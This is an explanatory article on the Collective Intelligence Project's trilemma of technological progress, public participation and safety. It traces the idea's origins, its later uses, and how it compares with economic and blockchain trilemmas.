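# The Collective Intelligence Project's trilemma of progress, participation and safety

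## What the Collective Intelligence Project claimed in 2023

The transformative technology trilemma is the supposed need for societies to give up technological progress, public participation or safety when they govern powerful new technologies. The phrase comes from "Solving the Transformative Technology Trilemma through Governance R&D", the founding whitepaper of a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). CIP argued that the people who govern new technologies tend to assume this trade-off is unavoidable, and that better ways of making collective decisions could secure all three goods.

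Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which they initially called an "incubator for new governance models". According to *About CIP*, Siddarth is executive director and previously worked as a political economist in Microsoft's Office of the CTO, while Huang is a board member and previously worked as a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind. *About CIP* does not mention Wang, and a 2024 profile in TIME names only Siddarth and Huang as founders. The founders' launch post, *Launching the Collective Intelligence Project*, asks for help raising $200,000 and mentions a grant they were no longer sure they could spend because it had come through the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CIP's *2024 Annual Report* describes it as a "nonprofit R&D lab" that gained its own charitable status in the United States that year. The RadicalxChange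 Foundation had previously been its fiscal sponsor (an established charity that handles money for a project without that status). CIP works with AI companies but accepts only philanthropic funding, according to its *Funding Partnerships*. Most recently, in *Democracy and AI* (2025), CIP describes its work as building "democratic infrastructure for AI".

The whitepaper is undated, but it came out around the beginning of February 2023. In the launch post, the founders say they are publishing it "today" and ask readers to share the news by the end of Monday, February 6, which matches the 2023 calendar. CIP already existed in some form, since Siddarth had described its goals to a conference on democracy in 2022, in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*.

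### The problem and the three goods

CIP uses "collective intelligence" to mean the way a group sets shared priorities and acts on them. Markets, elections, courts, standards bodies and the boards of universities and startups all do this. The founders credit these systems with building "incredible things" but think they are now failing. In their view, democratic institutions are too rigid to serve their constituents or to coordinate in a global crisis, and markets reduce many different values to cost, profit or share price. They see pandemics, climate change, plutocracy and catastrophic risks from technology as problems of collective intelligence, because all of them call for better ways of choosing priorities and carrying them out.

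CIP sees the failure most clearly in new technology. It defines transformative technologies as advances "with a high likelihood of significantly altering society", and gives birth control, air travel and the internet as examples. The founders also have AI, blockchain-based finance, bioengineering and the large-scale automation of labor in mind, though most of the projects they went on to propose concern AI. They worry that a small number of people and institutions, working from narrow assumptions, largely determine how a transformative technology turns out, at least in the early stages, even though it affects vast numbers of people and can change the long-term course of a civilization.

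Each of the three goods gets a definition of a few words:

- Progress means "advancing technological capabilities". The definition covers what a technology can do and leaves open whether anyone is better off for it.
- Participation means "enabling public input and self-determination".
- Safety means "avoiding disproportionate risks", so some risk is acceptable.

Participation is the most loosely defined of the three. People can participate in a technology by being able to use it (access), being asked for their views on it (input), or having the power to make decisions about it (control). CIP's definition includes input and self-determination, which sounds like control. But when the founders describe participation under free markets, they point to consumer choice, which is closer to access. The difference matters when judging a particular case because a company can offer a lot of access without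 any control.

### Three ways of giving something up

The founders object that the "camps" that have formed around technology governance "implicitly or explicitly assume" that significant trade-offs among progress, participation and safety are necessary. They write that this assumption "reliably leads" to one of three failure modes. *The Collective Intelligence Project*, a shorter statement of CIP's aims, associates each failure mode with a kind of person.

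| Failure mode | Given up | In exchange for | Kept at a basic level | Who tends toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Progress | Participation | "Market-forward builders" |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Safety | Progress | "Risk-averse technocrats" |
| Shared stagnation | Progress | Participation | Safety | "Participation-centered democrats" |

Capitalist acceleration rests on a belief in free markets and development for profit. People participate as consumers, who choose what to buy, and as investors, who choose what to fund. Those with the resources to take risks take them. The founders' examples, which are partly conjecture and introduced with "perhaps", are a proliferation of venture-funded startups in biotechnology and artificial general intelligence, all optimizing for growth; private geoengineering to offset climate change; and unregulated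 decentralized finance (financial services that run on blockchains without banks). The advantages they see are that decisions are decentralized and that money flows into advances society needs, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

They illustrate the danger with the same technique, CRISPR, which a startup could use to edit pathogens. This path also has little regulation or auditing and few public goods. They have a more specific worry about AI. Markets optimize for profit, which reduces everything else people value to a single number, and an AI system trained to maximize a reward does something similar. They write that letting markets steer such systems "could lead to catastrophic outcomes".

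Supporters of authoritarian technocracy believe that advanced technology is safe only in the hands of a few companies, states or individuals. They also assume that broad participation is too dangerous, too slow or too hard to coordinate, or that it produces worse decisions. They reason that control has to become more severe as the world gets more dangerous. Technology keeps advancing under such a regime, but much of the advance goes into mass monitoring, which weakens privacy, free speech and due process.

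CIP gives two examples. One is the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom which, in CIP's description, advocates total global surveillance as a response to catastrophic technological risks. The other is the Chinese Communist Party's response to Covid-19, with its strict monitoring and regulation. The founders grant that people on this path understand risk and try to avoid it, and that a pandemic response is "possibly easier" to coordinate this way. Against that they set three costs:

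- Rule without participation risks losing its legitimacy. They cite the protests against China's zero-Covid policy and the policy's abrupt reversal.
- Central planners lack information. The founders refer to the economic calculation problem, the argument that without market prices a planner cannot work out where resources would do the most good, and to the difficulty of gathering representative information at the center.
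- Autocracy is unjust in itself, however well it performs.

Shared stagnation combines a dislike of technology with worry that the current direction of progress is worsening climate change, inequality, bias and discrimination. People on this path often want more direct democracy and more local production, and they aim, openly or not, to hold back technological advances. Their tools range from regulation and antitrust law to outright calls to stop investing in technology and pursue degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of production and consumption. The founders say that recent European Union policy "points in this direction", but they don't specify which policy.

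The benefits the founders list are shared power and the measures that tend to come with it, such as protecting privacy, distributing wealth and regulating harm. The losses arise because society invests too little in building things such as nuclear power, public health and new medicines. The founders also think people in this camp undervalue large-scale coordination, whether through international bodies or large-scale production.

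### The fourth path

CIP's alternative is "a plurality" of decision-making systems that together serve progress, participation and safety. Its founders propose a research program to develop and test processes for finding possible actions, choosing among them and carrying them out. The public would also have a continuing say in what counts as a good outcome.

The founders accept that a society may sometimes have to choose among progress, participation and safety. Immediately after stating their goal in the whitepaper, they write that when "trade-offs must be made", these should be based on material outcomes and on the best available means of gathering information and preferences, "not preconceived assumptions". Taken alone, the title's reference to "solving" the trilemma and the shorter statement's claim that "collective flourishing requires all three" suggest that a society with good enough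 institutions never has to choose.

That sentence makes the claim much weaker than "all three can always be had". The founders still charge that people give up one of the goods before checking whether they need to. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, their rule is to look at the evidence, find out what people want, and then decide. On this reading, a society could examine a technology carefully, consult its members, choose to slow the technology down, and still be on the fourth path. It would be in shared stagnation if it had assumed from the outset that public control and technical advance could not go together. The founders do not estimate how often real trade-offs will occur or how large they will be.

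CIP calls the first half of its research program value elicitation, which means finding out what a group of people believe and want, and combining the answers into something a decision-maker can use. The founders complain that much talk of democratizing technology skips this step, and they consider national elections too crude a tool for it. In a 2022 talk, Siddarth's example of democratic input done well was the algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients, which experts, auditors and deliberative panels all helped design. The process took ten years, which she thought might be acceptable for a few decisions with very high stakes, but "not for everything".

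Hence the interest in faster or more scalable tools. The whitepaper names a good many and explains few of them. In brief:

- Liquid democracy lets each voter either vote directly on an issue or hand the vote to a delegate they trust, and take it back later.
- Quadratic voting gives each voter a budget of credits and makes additional votes on the same issue increasingly expensive (one vote costs one credit, two cost four, three cost nine), so that people spend heavily only on what they care about most.
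- Quadratic funding divides a pool of matching money among projects in a way that favors many small donors over a few large ones. In the basic formula a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who give $1 each bring it $10,000, whereas one person who gives $100 brings it $100. In practice the organizers scale the payments down to fit the pool. Gitcoin, a funding platform, has used the method for public goods.
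- Retroactive funding pays for a project after it has proved useful.
- Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot (the technical word is sortition) bring together a cross-section of ordinary people, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.
- Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so that the price works as a group forecast of its probability.
- Pol.is is software on which participants write short statements and vote on one another's. It sorts people by their voting patterns and picks out the statements that find agreement across the groups. The founders point to its use in Taiwan as a basis for legislation.

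The Collective Intelligence Project expects machine learning to help run such processes at scale, for instance by summarizing arguments or finding comments that bridge opposing views. It also suggests giving the results some formal weight. An organization could elect its board democratically, create an assembly of a platform's users to make key decisions, or replace one board member with a collective decision-making mechanism.

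The second half of the program is remaking technology institutions, because the founders think knowing what people want achieves little if nobody with power acts on it. Transformative technology takes a lot of capital, so a few private firms and rich governments steer it. The usual form is the venture-funded startup, which they think works well for businesses with few physical assets, fast growth and low accountability. They call it "dangerous" for infrastructure a society depends on, and equally so as the default way of distributing the returns from AI, which they expect could grow exponentially. They wanted to assemble a range of other legal and financial forms and have multiple examples running within 18 months. These would draw on cooperatives, benefit corporations (companies whose charters commit them to a public benefit as well as profit), trusts that hold a company to a fixed purpose,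 and several other models.

### The projects CIP promised

The founders told readers of the launch post that they "prioritize pilots over papers", and the whitepaper contains a list of work under way or about to start. On value elicitation they promised:

- a citizens' assembly on how to align AI systems with a group's values, beginning with decisions about the deployment of language models;
- strategies for using language models in deliberative democracy, which they would test with a new discussion platform (SpeakEasy on CIP's website, Narwhal in a PDF version from the Collective Intelligence Project that is otherwise nearly identical);
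- experiments with liquid democracy in the design of recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online, with content moderation first;
- support for allied projects, among them Pol.is, RadicalXChange and New Public.

On institutions the list was:

- a "CI corporation", a model for companies in which investors' returns stop at a cap, along with the funding bodies and legal work it would need;
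- an academic workshop with the Cooperative AI Foundation on using AI to improve or design human institutions;
- research with the office of the US congresswoman Sara Jacobs on governing generative AI models in a way that accounts for the "commons-based nature" of the problems they raise;
- proposals for more democratic ways of financing shared goods, from vouchers and bounties to public matching funds.

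CIP also planned an almanac of other people's experiments and a program of small grants. The founders wrote that many of the mechanisms on their list looked promising in theory but lacked empirical data on how well they work in different settings. Their practical goal was "concrete changes in real-world processes".

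## Where the argument came from and who has used it

Much of the whitepaper's argument is older than CIP. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticized the direction of AI development and called for a more participatory alternative. Siddarth and one of her co-authors, the economist Glen Weyl, were both then at Microsoft and the RadicalxChange Foundation. The other co-authors included Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard. Weyl, Acemoglu and Allen later became CIP affiliates. The paper contains early versions of two of the failure modes and of the fourth path, but no trilemma.

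### The 2021 case against centralized AI

The paper criticizes "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the leading companies fund and build it. The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", the socialism of real countries as opposed to the theory. The paper finds commitments to competition with humans, autonomy and centralization in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory. The companies compete with humans in the sense that they judge a machine by whether it can match and then outperform people. Autonomy is the machine's ability to work without human input or oversight. Centralization follows from the other two, because developers who value a machine for how much it does by itself have reason to put as many resources as they can into it and to involve as few people as possible.

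Their main example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They write that Microsoft invested $1 billion in its development in a single year through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. By their estimate, the ratio of money to people was roughly the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet Union's planning agency, in 1975. The comparison supports their point about how few people directed the money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had anything like the power of Gosplan, which planned investment for a whole economy.

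The authors also deny that this concentration produces much progress. They rely on Acemoglu's research with the economist Pascual Restrepo, which separates two effects of technology on workers' share of national income: displacement, when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share held steady. Afterwards, displacement exceeded reinstatement, workers' share fell, and productivity grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

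Siddarth and colleagues concede that this automation did not use the tools people now call AI, so the figures are evidence about AI only by analogy. They argue that a machine about as good as a person replaces the person while adding little output, so matching people is a poor goal. They prefer technology that does what people are bad at. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, for complementing the work of medical researchers.

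The paper's closest match to authoritarian technocracy is its argument about two visions of the future. Optimists expect a small, well-funded group to build general AI and deliver spectacular benefits to everyone. Pessimists fear a catastrophe unless a small group keeps such systems under tight control. Both visions put a few engineers in charge. The authors object that central planners cannot absorb local knowledge, so these planners optimize the few things they can measure to the detriment of everything else.

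They apply the same reasoning to the supposed AI race between the West and China. They argue that if both sides compete to build autonomous AI, both will end up with a technical elite in control, whatever their political systems. Their alternative "breaks through the binary of surveillance capitalism and a surveillance state" with democratic participation. This argument already contains most of the trilemma, with a market-led danger, a state-led danger and a participatory way to avoid both. The only hint of shared stagnation is their complaint that people who try to restrain AI tend to end up on the defensive, without a positive vision of technology.

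The paper argues for "digital plurality", a mix of decentralized projects that complement human abilities, build on one another and let people deliberate about goals. The authors' examples include the personal computer, the internet, Wikipedia and Taiwan's online consultations. They say they have no empirical measure of what such projects achieve together, because existing research programs don't try to measure that kind of value.

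AI systems now do much skilled work with little supervision, which weakens the paper's argument that autonomy was an unproductive technical goal. The concern about who controls such systems does not depend on that argument, and is the part CIP kept.

### From the paper to the whitepaper

Siddarth's talk at the 2022 workshop on reimagining democracy, run by the security expert Bruce Schneier, documents a link between the paper and CIP. She introduced CIP's goals, used the phrase "actually existing AI", which she credited to herself and her co-authors, and repeated the paper's claim that intelligence is social rather than autonomous. She referred to "Danielle" on the need to share power and to "Glen" on pluralism, evidently meaning Allen and Weyl.

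The talk is more practical than the paper. Siddarth proposed changes at three levels:

- In the technology itself, coalitions could represent people's preferences about the use of their data, and the people whose work trains a model could own part of it.
- In governance, language models could summarize and translate views in large public deliberations, and outside bodies could audit AI systems.
- In society more broadly, public matching funds could come with a say in how a company is run, and startups could pass into community ownership.

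Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, find it hard partly because nobody can say what those values are. Siddarth replied that laws, contracts, elections and markets all exist to work through disagreements about values, and that no single formula for humanity's values will ever replace them.

She asked what it would take to "truly accelerate technological progress in the collective interest", so she was concerned with progress too. But she did not mention a trilemma or set progress, participation and safety against one another. The founders seem to have first done so in the whitepaper. The whitepaper traces the Collective Intelligence Project's plans for new institutions to its founders' earlier work on data intermediaries, decentralized governance, internet standards and pandemic prevention, but it does not cite *How AI Fails Us*. The evidence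 for that paper's influence is that Siddarth helped write both documents and drew on the paper when she presented CIP in public.

### Similar ideas elsewhere

Weyl later made a similar argument with Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, in the book *Plurality* (2024), which they wrote with many other contributors. In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they describe an avoidable conflict between technology and democracy. They take the names of three ideologies from the computer game *Civilization VI*. Under "Synthetic Technocracy", AI makes goods abundant, governments redistribute the gains, and a central authority controls access to dangerous systems. Under "Corporate Libertarianism", cryptography and online networks free individuals from governments and leave most things to markets. Weyl and Tang favor the third, "Digital Democracy".

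| | Siddarth and colleagues | CIP's whitepaper | *A Widening Gulf* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-led danger | Surveillance capitalism | Capitalist acceleration | Corporate Libertarianism |
| Danger from central control | Surveillance state, or rule by engineers | Authoritarian technocracy | Synthetic Technocracy |
| Where companies building general AI belong | Central planning | Capitalist acceleration | Synthetic Technocracy |
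| Main source of stagnation | Technology aimed at replacing workers | Participation combined with hostility to technology | Technocracy and libertarianism together |
| Alternative | Digital plurality | A plurality of collective decision-making systems | Digital Democracy |

The schemes differ on AI companies. CIP's founders put startups building general AI under capitalist acceleration, while Weyl, Tang and their co-authors associate OpenAI and DeepMind with technocracy, much as the 2021 paper compared them to central planners. Both descriptions are plausible, since such a company can seek profit and also believe that only a few careful organizations should build the technology.

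*Plurality* and CIP's trilemma also differ on stagnation. According to *Plurality*, American productivity has grown about half as fast in the last half-century as it did in the middle of the twentieth century. The book puts much of the blame on technology designed to automate work and on policy that deferred to free markets. On that account, more participation could help cure stagnation, whereas in CIP's third failure mode, people give up progress in exchange for participation. *Plurality* comes closer to CIP's view when it criticizes democracies for cutting public research spending as a share of the economy and for being slow to adopt technology. It says that local opposition overwhelmed even modest experiments such as the smart-city project of Google's Sidewalk Labs.

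The similarity does not show that the whitepaper drew on *Plurality*. The chapter quotes an essay from October 2023, eight months after CIP's launch, and does not mention CIP or the trilemma. The whitepaper may have influenced *Plurality*, but this is undocumented. Siddarth and Weyl had already worked together and had thanked Tang for comments on the 2021 paper, so a shared background adequately explains the similarity.

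There is less to connect CIP with *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2022), which proposes treating AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war as collective intelligence problems. That is close to what CIP's founders say about the world's most pressing challenges. But Yang and Sandberg mean processing scattered information effectively, which a good network of experts might do without asking the public anything. CIP's version also includes deciding what the group wants.

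CIP's founders, Siddarth, Huang and Wang, call the trilemma "a useful companion to the idea of differential technological development" in their launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, arguing that societies should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

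The idea depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose scientists will eventually invent both a cheap way to make a deadly virus and a way to produce vaccines within days. A world that gets the vaccines ten years before the virus is much safer than one that gets them ten years after, even though both end up with the same technologies. Governments and funders can therefore reduce risk without stopping any technology forever, by paying for the vaccine research now and restricting the virus research until the defenses are ready.

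This complicates the trilemma, because the whitepaper defines progress as advancing what technology can do. Differential development treats progress as many separate advances, some of which make people safer. Funding the vaccine work increases both progress and safety, while funding the virus work increases progress but reduces safety. The question is then which advances should come first, rather than how much progress to give up.

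Bostrom's principle does not specify who should judge which technologies are dangerous, so a committee of experts could apply it in secret. The trilemma adds participation, which fits the founders' statement to the forum's readers that good decisions require more than either taking people's input or leaving matters to experts. They also expected "productive worldview disagreements" with those readers. The launch post shows that the founders saw a connection to differential development, but the whitepaper does not mention the idea, so it is unclear whether they started from it.

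### How CIP's own wording changed

CIP has made stronger and weaker versions of its claim, sometimes at nearly the same time. *The Collective Intelligence Project* says that collective flourishing "requires all three". That statement was on CIP's website by February 16, 2023, about two weeks after the more cautious whitepaper came out.

The second failure mode exists in two versions. On CIP's website, technocrats give up participation for safety. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Whitepaper* (2026), a PDF copy of the founding document hosted on an Aalto University website, the heading is "Sacrificing participation for progress while maintaining basic safety". On CIP's website, each good is favored in one failure mode and sacrificed in another, while in the PDF progress is favored in two and safety in none. The PDF heading suits the engineers in the 2021 paper, who take control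 to build powerful AI, but the website heading better suits the founders' own explanation of technocracy.

Later statements vary as well. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, from March 2024, gives CIP's goal as "to ensure that progress, participation, and safety don't have to trade off". This makes compatibility a goal and leaves open whether the three conflict today. In an essay for WIRED, Siddarth made a narrower claim, that progress and participation need not trade off. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, CIP assumes that some conflicts exist and wants the public to help settle difficult trade-offs, "for example between safety and innovation".

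Siddarth gives the strongest version of the argument in her TED talk, *How AI and democracy can fix each other*. She says it is impossible to have any one of progress, safety and democratic participation without the others. She then warns that a society that settles for two of the three will end up with centralized control or chaos. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because nobody could settle for two if each depended on the rest. She may mean that a society can have two for a while but cannot keep them. That prediction would be much bolder than the whitepaper's complaint that people assume trade-offs without checking. Unlike the whitepaper, she does not treat stagnation as a separate danger.

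By the end of 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project was describing the problem differently. In its *2024 Annual Report*, it asked whether the coming economic changes would benefit "the many" or empower "the few". It called the state of AI progress "exciting" and described its approach as bringing collective intelligence directly into AI development through partnerships with leading AI companies and governments. It now wanted to build the infrastructure that would someday make collective benefit from AI "inevitable".

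The Mozilla Foundation's *Collective Intelligence Project*, an undated profile in CIP's own words, lists three risks: power concentration, loss of democratic freedom and the erosion of pluralism. It offers "democratic infrastructure" in response, a phrase CIP also used in *Democracy and AI* in 2025. All three risks are failures of participation, specifically of control. Safety is less prominent, appearing in a warning that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to govern it. CIP opposes concentrated power in the profile, and no longer presents itself as standing between three camps that each undervalue something.

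This is closer to the 2021 paper than to the whitepaper. It also makes CIP's position easier to test in one respect, since it is simpler to check who has the power to make a decision than whether a society has enough progress, participation and safety all at once.

### Who else has used the trilemma

The most prominent outside use of the idea is "How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy", a November 2023 TIME essay by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Daniel Privitera, who runs an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin. They treat the trilemma as either-or thinking that creates false polarization. People who care most about one goal come to see supporters of the others as opponents, even where a single policy could serve all three. This matches the whitepaper, in which the Collective Intelligence Project's founders also blame an assumption that the camps share.

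Bengio and Privitera propose to restrict access to dangerous AI systems while making oversight of AI more democratic. Whether this delivers "all three" depends on what counts as participation. The public would have more say over the rules, but people could not freely use or modify the most dangerous systems. Someone who thinks participation means self-government would see a gain, while someone who thinks it means open access to technology would see participation sacrificed for safety, as in authoritarian technocracy.

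Progress raises a similar difficulty, because a government that keeps developers away from a dangerous system probably slows some advances in capability, which is all the whitepaper means by progress. Bengio and Privitera can still claim to protect progress if they mean the beneficial kind, as a supporter of differential development would. Their essay proposes a way to reconcile the three goods but provides no evidence that it would work. Bengio said in a later Transformer interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, that AI was still advancing much faster than the ability to manage its risks.

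Researchers have not tested the trilemma either. The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades how far an organization has handed decisions about AI to a democratic process. This gives the vague idea of participation a scale, based on control rather than access. A test would also have to measure how progress and safety change as an organization moves up the scale, which the framework does not do.

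*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is less closely related to the trilemma, which it does not discuss in the body of the paper. It argues that the usual tests of AI models, which score single answers and average the results, hide the hardest cases. In these cases, goals conflict, groups with a legitimate stake disagree, or the model lacks the information to answer responsibly. The paper cites CIP's *Roadmap* once, in a passage on whether affected communities have authority over what developers measure, how they combine conflicting views and when a rule should bind everyone. It also cites the experiment that CIP ran with the AI company Anthropic.

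Bao and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to difficult requests by giving 91 prompts to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognized the difficulty and handled it properly, or 27.2% when partial successes are counted. These results have no bearing on whether societies must choose between progress, participation and safety. But Bao and colleagues also describe how goals that people can normally achieve together sometimes become incompatible in a particular case, which fits the whitepaper's more careful wording.

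CIP has had more visible influence than its trilemma. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, Siddarth and Huang were the opening speakers at the OpenAI Forum, the company's series of events for outside experts, around the time OpenAI decided to fund experiments in democratic decisions about AI. The invitation shows that OpenAI was interested in CIP and its methods, but not that anyone there accepted CIP's account of why technology governance fails, since a company can use public consultation without believing in a trilemma.

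Judging by this record, the trilemma has had a small influence. Two well-placed authors adopted it in a magazine essay within a year of its publication, and CIP's founders repeated it in talks and reports before giving more attention to concentrated power. Academics have focused mainly on CIP's methods and experiments.

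## What kind of trilemma it is

Economists, political scientists and engineers use the word "trilemma" for claims of very different strength. The strictest trilemmas follow from stated assumptions, so anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept that no one can reach all three goals. Others are patterns people have noticed and named. CIP's trilemma is unusual because CIP's founders describe the trade-off mainly to argue that people accept it too readily.

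### Three older trilemmas

The impossible trinity of international economics grew out of work by Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming in the early 1960s. A government may want a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders, and control of its own interest rates, but it can have any two of these, not all three. Suppose a country fixes its currency, the crown, at ten to the dollar and lets anyone move money in or out. Interest rates are 5% both there and in the United States. The country's central bank then cuts its rate to 2% to help a weak economy.

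1. An investor borrows 1,000 crowns at 2%, exchanges them for $100 and lends the dollars at 5%. A year later the investor has $105, worth 1,050 crowns, owes 1,020 and keeps 30.
2. The profit is almost free of risk as long as the exchange rate holds, so many investors do the same, and all of them sell crowns for dollars.
3. To stop the crown from falling, the central bank has to buy those crowns with its own dollars. This also takes crowns out of circulation, which pushes the interest rate back up.
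4. The bank has a limited supply of dollars. Before they run out, it must return to a rate of about 5%, let the crown fall, or stop people from moving money abroad.

Each of the three ways out of the trilemma gives up one of the goals. The interest rate at home is *i* = *i\** + *d*, where *i\** is the rate abroad and *d* is how fast investors expect the currency to lose value. If they trust the fixed exchange rate, *d* is zero and the two interest rates must be equal. In practice the limit is less strict, because investors also care about risk and governments can partly restrict capital. But it still shows in Hong Kong, which ties its currency to the US dollar, lets money move freely and has interest rates that largely follow American ones.

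The economist Dani Rodrik's political trilemma describes a contested pattern. It has no equation, but Rodrik makes a serious argument that deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics cannot all go together. The mechanism is that different national rules on banking, labor or product safety make it costly to trade across borders, so full integration needs common rules. If governments adopt whatever rules international markets favor, voters lose their say. If a democracy above the national level makes the rules, states lose their sovereignty. If each country's voters keep their own rules, integration stays limited. How binding the trilemma is depends on what counts as deep integration, since ordinary trade leaves plenty of room for national democracy. Voters can also choose to bind themselves to common rules.

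The blockchain trilemma is even looser. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and its decentralization, security and scalability (the ability to handle a growing workload) supposedly conflict. In *Deconstructing the Decentralization Trilemma*, Halpin (2020) credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and calls it a truism that nobody had rigorously analyzed.

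*From Concept to Measurement* (Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev, 2025), a review of 165 studies, treats the trilemma as an "analytical lens" and contrasts it with the CAP theorem, a proved result about databases spread over several computers. Suppose a fault splits a bank's database in two, and a customer withdraws money through one half. Until the halves reconnect, the other half must either stop answering queries about the account or risk reporting the old balance, however the database is designed.

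Blockchain designers can often avoid trading one goal for another. Letting fewer computers approve each batch of transactions makes a network faster, but it concentrates power only if the same few computers always approve them. Rotating the job can spread influence evenly over time. Decentralization can even improve security, because an attacker then has to take over more computers. Aliyu and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a trade-off should specify which measurable things it links, what mechanism links them and under what assumptions. The choice of measure also matters, because unequal ownership of a blockchain's currency, for instance, is good evidence of concentrated power only if owning the currency gives people influence over approvals.

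| Trilemma | Goals | Source of the conflict | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible trinity | Fixed exchange rate, free capital movement, control of interest rates | Investors move money to wherever it earns more | Derived from assumptions |
| Rodrik's | Deep integration, national sovereignty, democracy | Integration needs common rules | Contested pattern |
| Blockchain | Decentralization, security, scalability | Varies with the design | Contested pattern |
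| CIP's | Progress, participation, safety | People's assumption that the goals conflict | Claim about how people govern |

CIP's whitepaper does not meet this standard, because it gives no measures for any of the three goods. A more precise claim might be that if a citizens' assembly has to approve every new AI model, and cannot start work until the model is finished, companies will release models later. This version includes a form of participation, a measure of progress, a mechanism and an assumption. It also makes a possible remedy easier to see, which is for the assembly to set its conditions while the developers are still working.

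In *The politics of technology in the Anthropocene*, the political theorist Arias-Maldonado proposes a mechanism for a similar trilemma, and it counts against CIP. Innovations come from many unpredictable sources, and their side effects become clear only after people have adopted them. The public therefore cannot pick out the good ones in advance, and trying to do so would slow innovation. Arias-Maldonado concludes that a society cannot have innovation, political control and social consensus at the same time. Consensus adds little to the argument, because on this account society may or may not reach it under either tight or loose control, so the conflict is between innovation and control in advance. Arias-Maldonado accepts that citizens can usefully help assess a technology's impact, which leaves room for much of what CIP wants to do.

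In Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato describes an "AI trilemma" of democratic accountability, public control of AI infrastructure and technological competitiveness. In Fortunato's view, China gives up accountability, the United States gives up public control, and Europe risks its competitiveness. Three cases cannot show whether combining all three goals is impossible or just hasn't been done yet. Fortunato raises this question and, like CIP's founders, takes the more hopeful view that different choices about ownership, investment and institutions could change the result.

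### Four separate claims

CIP and its founders have made four claims about the trilemma:

- People who govern technology assume that progress, participation and safety conflict.
- This assumption usually leads to one of the three failure modes.
- Better ways of making collective decisions can secure all three goods.
- None of the three goods is possible without the other two.

The whitepaper makes all of these claims except the one about mutual dependence, which comes from Siddarth's TED talk. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

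Interviews and policy documents could show whether people assume trade-offs. The claim that they do would be wrong if most people in the three camps thought the goods were compatible, or had accepted a trade-off only after looking at the evidence. Worry about a trade-off is common. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) list the fear that democratic processes would slow AI down among the standard objections to their proposals, and answer that such processes can be slow but need not be. But some people who believe in a trade-off, such as Arias-Maldonado, have reasons for it. The whitepaper also says that the camps may make the assumption "implicitly", which makes the claim hard to refute, because a critic can read an implicit assumption into almost any decision that favors one good over another.

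Testing whether governance usually falls into the three failure modes would require a fair sample of technologies and a rule for classifying them. The claim would fail if most cases kept all three goods at a decent level or went wrong in other ways. CIP's founders do not assign their own examples of transformative technologies to failure modes, and one of those examples, air travel, is hard to classify. Flying became far safer under strict public regulation while the number of passengers grew enormously. Passengers never had much control over the industry, but "authoritarian technocracy" is a poor description of it. The founders also say that the assumption *leads* to the failures, so a researcher would have to check whether people who don't make it do any better.

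The claim that better processes can secure progress, participation and safety together is about what is possible, so one well-documented success would establish it for that case. Failures could not strictly disprove it, however many there were, because the next process might work. To disprove it, someone would have to derive the conflict between the three goals from assumptions that CIP accepts, as economists do for the impossible trinity. Even without such a proof, a long run of failures by well-designed and well-funded projects would be a good reason to stop believing the claim.

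Mutual dependence is the easiest to refute, because one lasting counterexample is enough. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit while its citizens had almost no say in how the country was run. Siddarth may mean only that such progress doesn't last, but then the claim needs a time limit. Without one, its defenders can dismiss every counterexample as temporary.

Mutual dependence also fits badly with the complaint that people assume trade-offs. If no good is possible without the others, there are no trade-offs to find and no need to check the evidence for them. Mutual dependence would itself be one of the "preconceived assumptions" that the founders object to. It would also contradict the failure modes, since capitalist acceleration is supposed to deliver progress at the expense of safety. The complaint is most useful if some trade-offs are real and others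 are not, because people then have to check which are real.

### Six possible sacrifices

A society might give up any one of the three goods to gain either of the other two, which makes six possible sacrifices. The whitepaper names three of them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Given up | Gained | Whitepaper's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Progress | Capitalist acceleration | A company skips tests to launch a product sooner |
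| Participation | Safety | Authoritarian technocracy | Officials monitor everyone to prevent an attack |
| Progress | Participation | Shared stagnation | Citizens win a veto over new technology and block most of it |
| Progress | Safety | None | Regulators halt research until they understand its risks |
| Participation | Progress | None | A government builds a reactor over local objections |
| Safety | Participation | None | A laboratory publishes a dangerous design so that anyone can use it |

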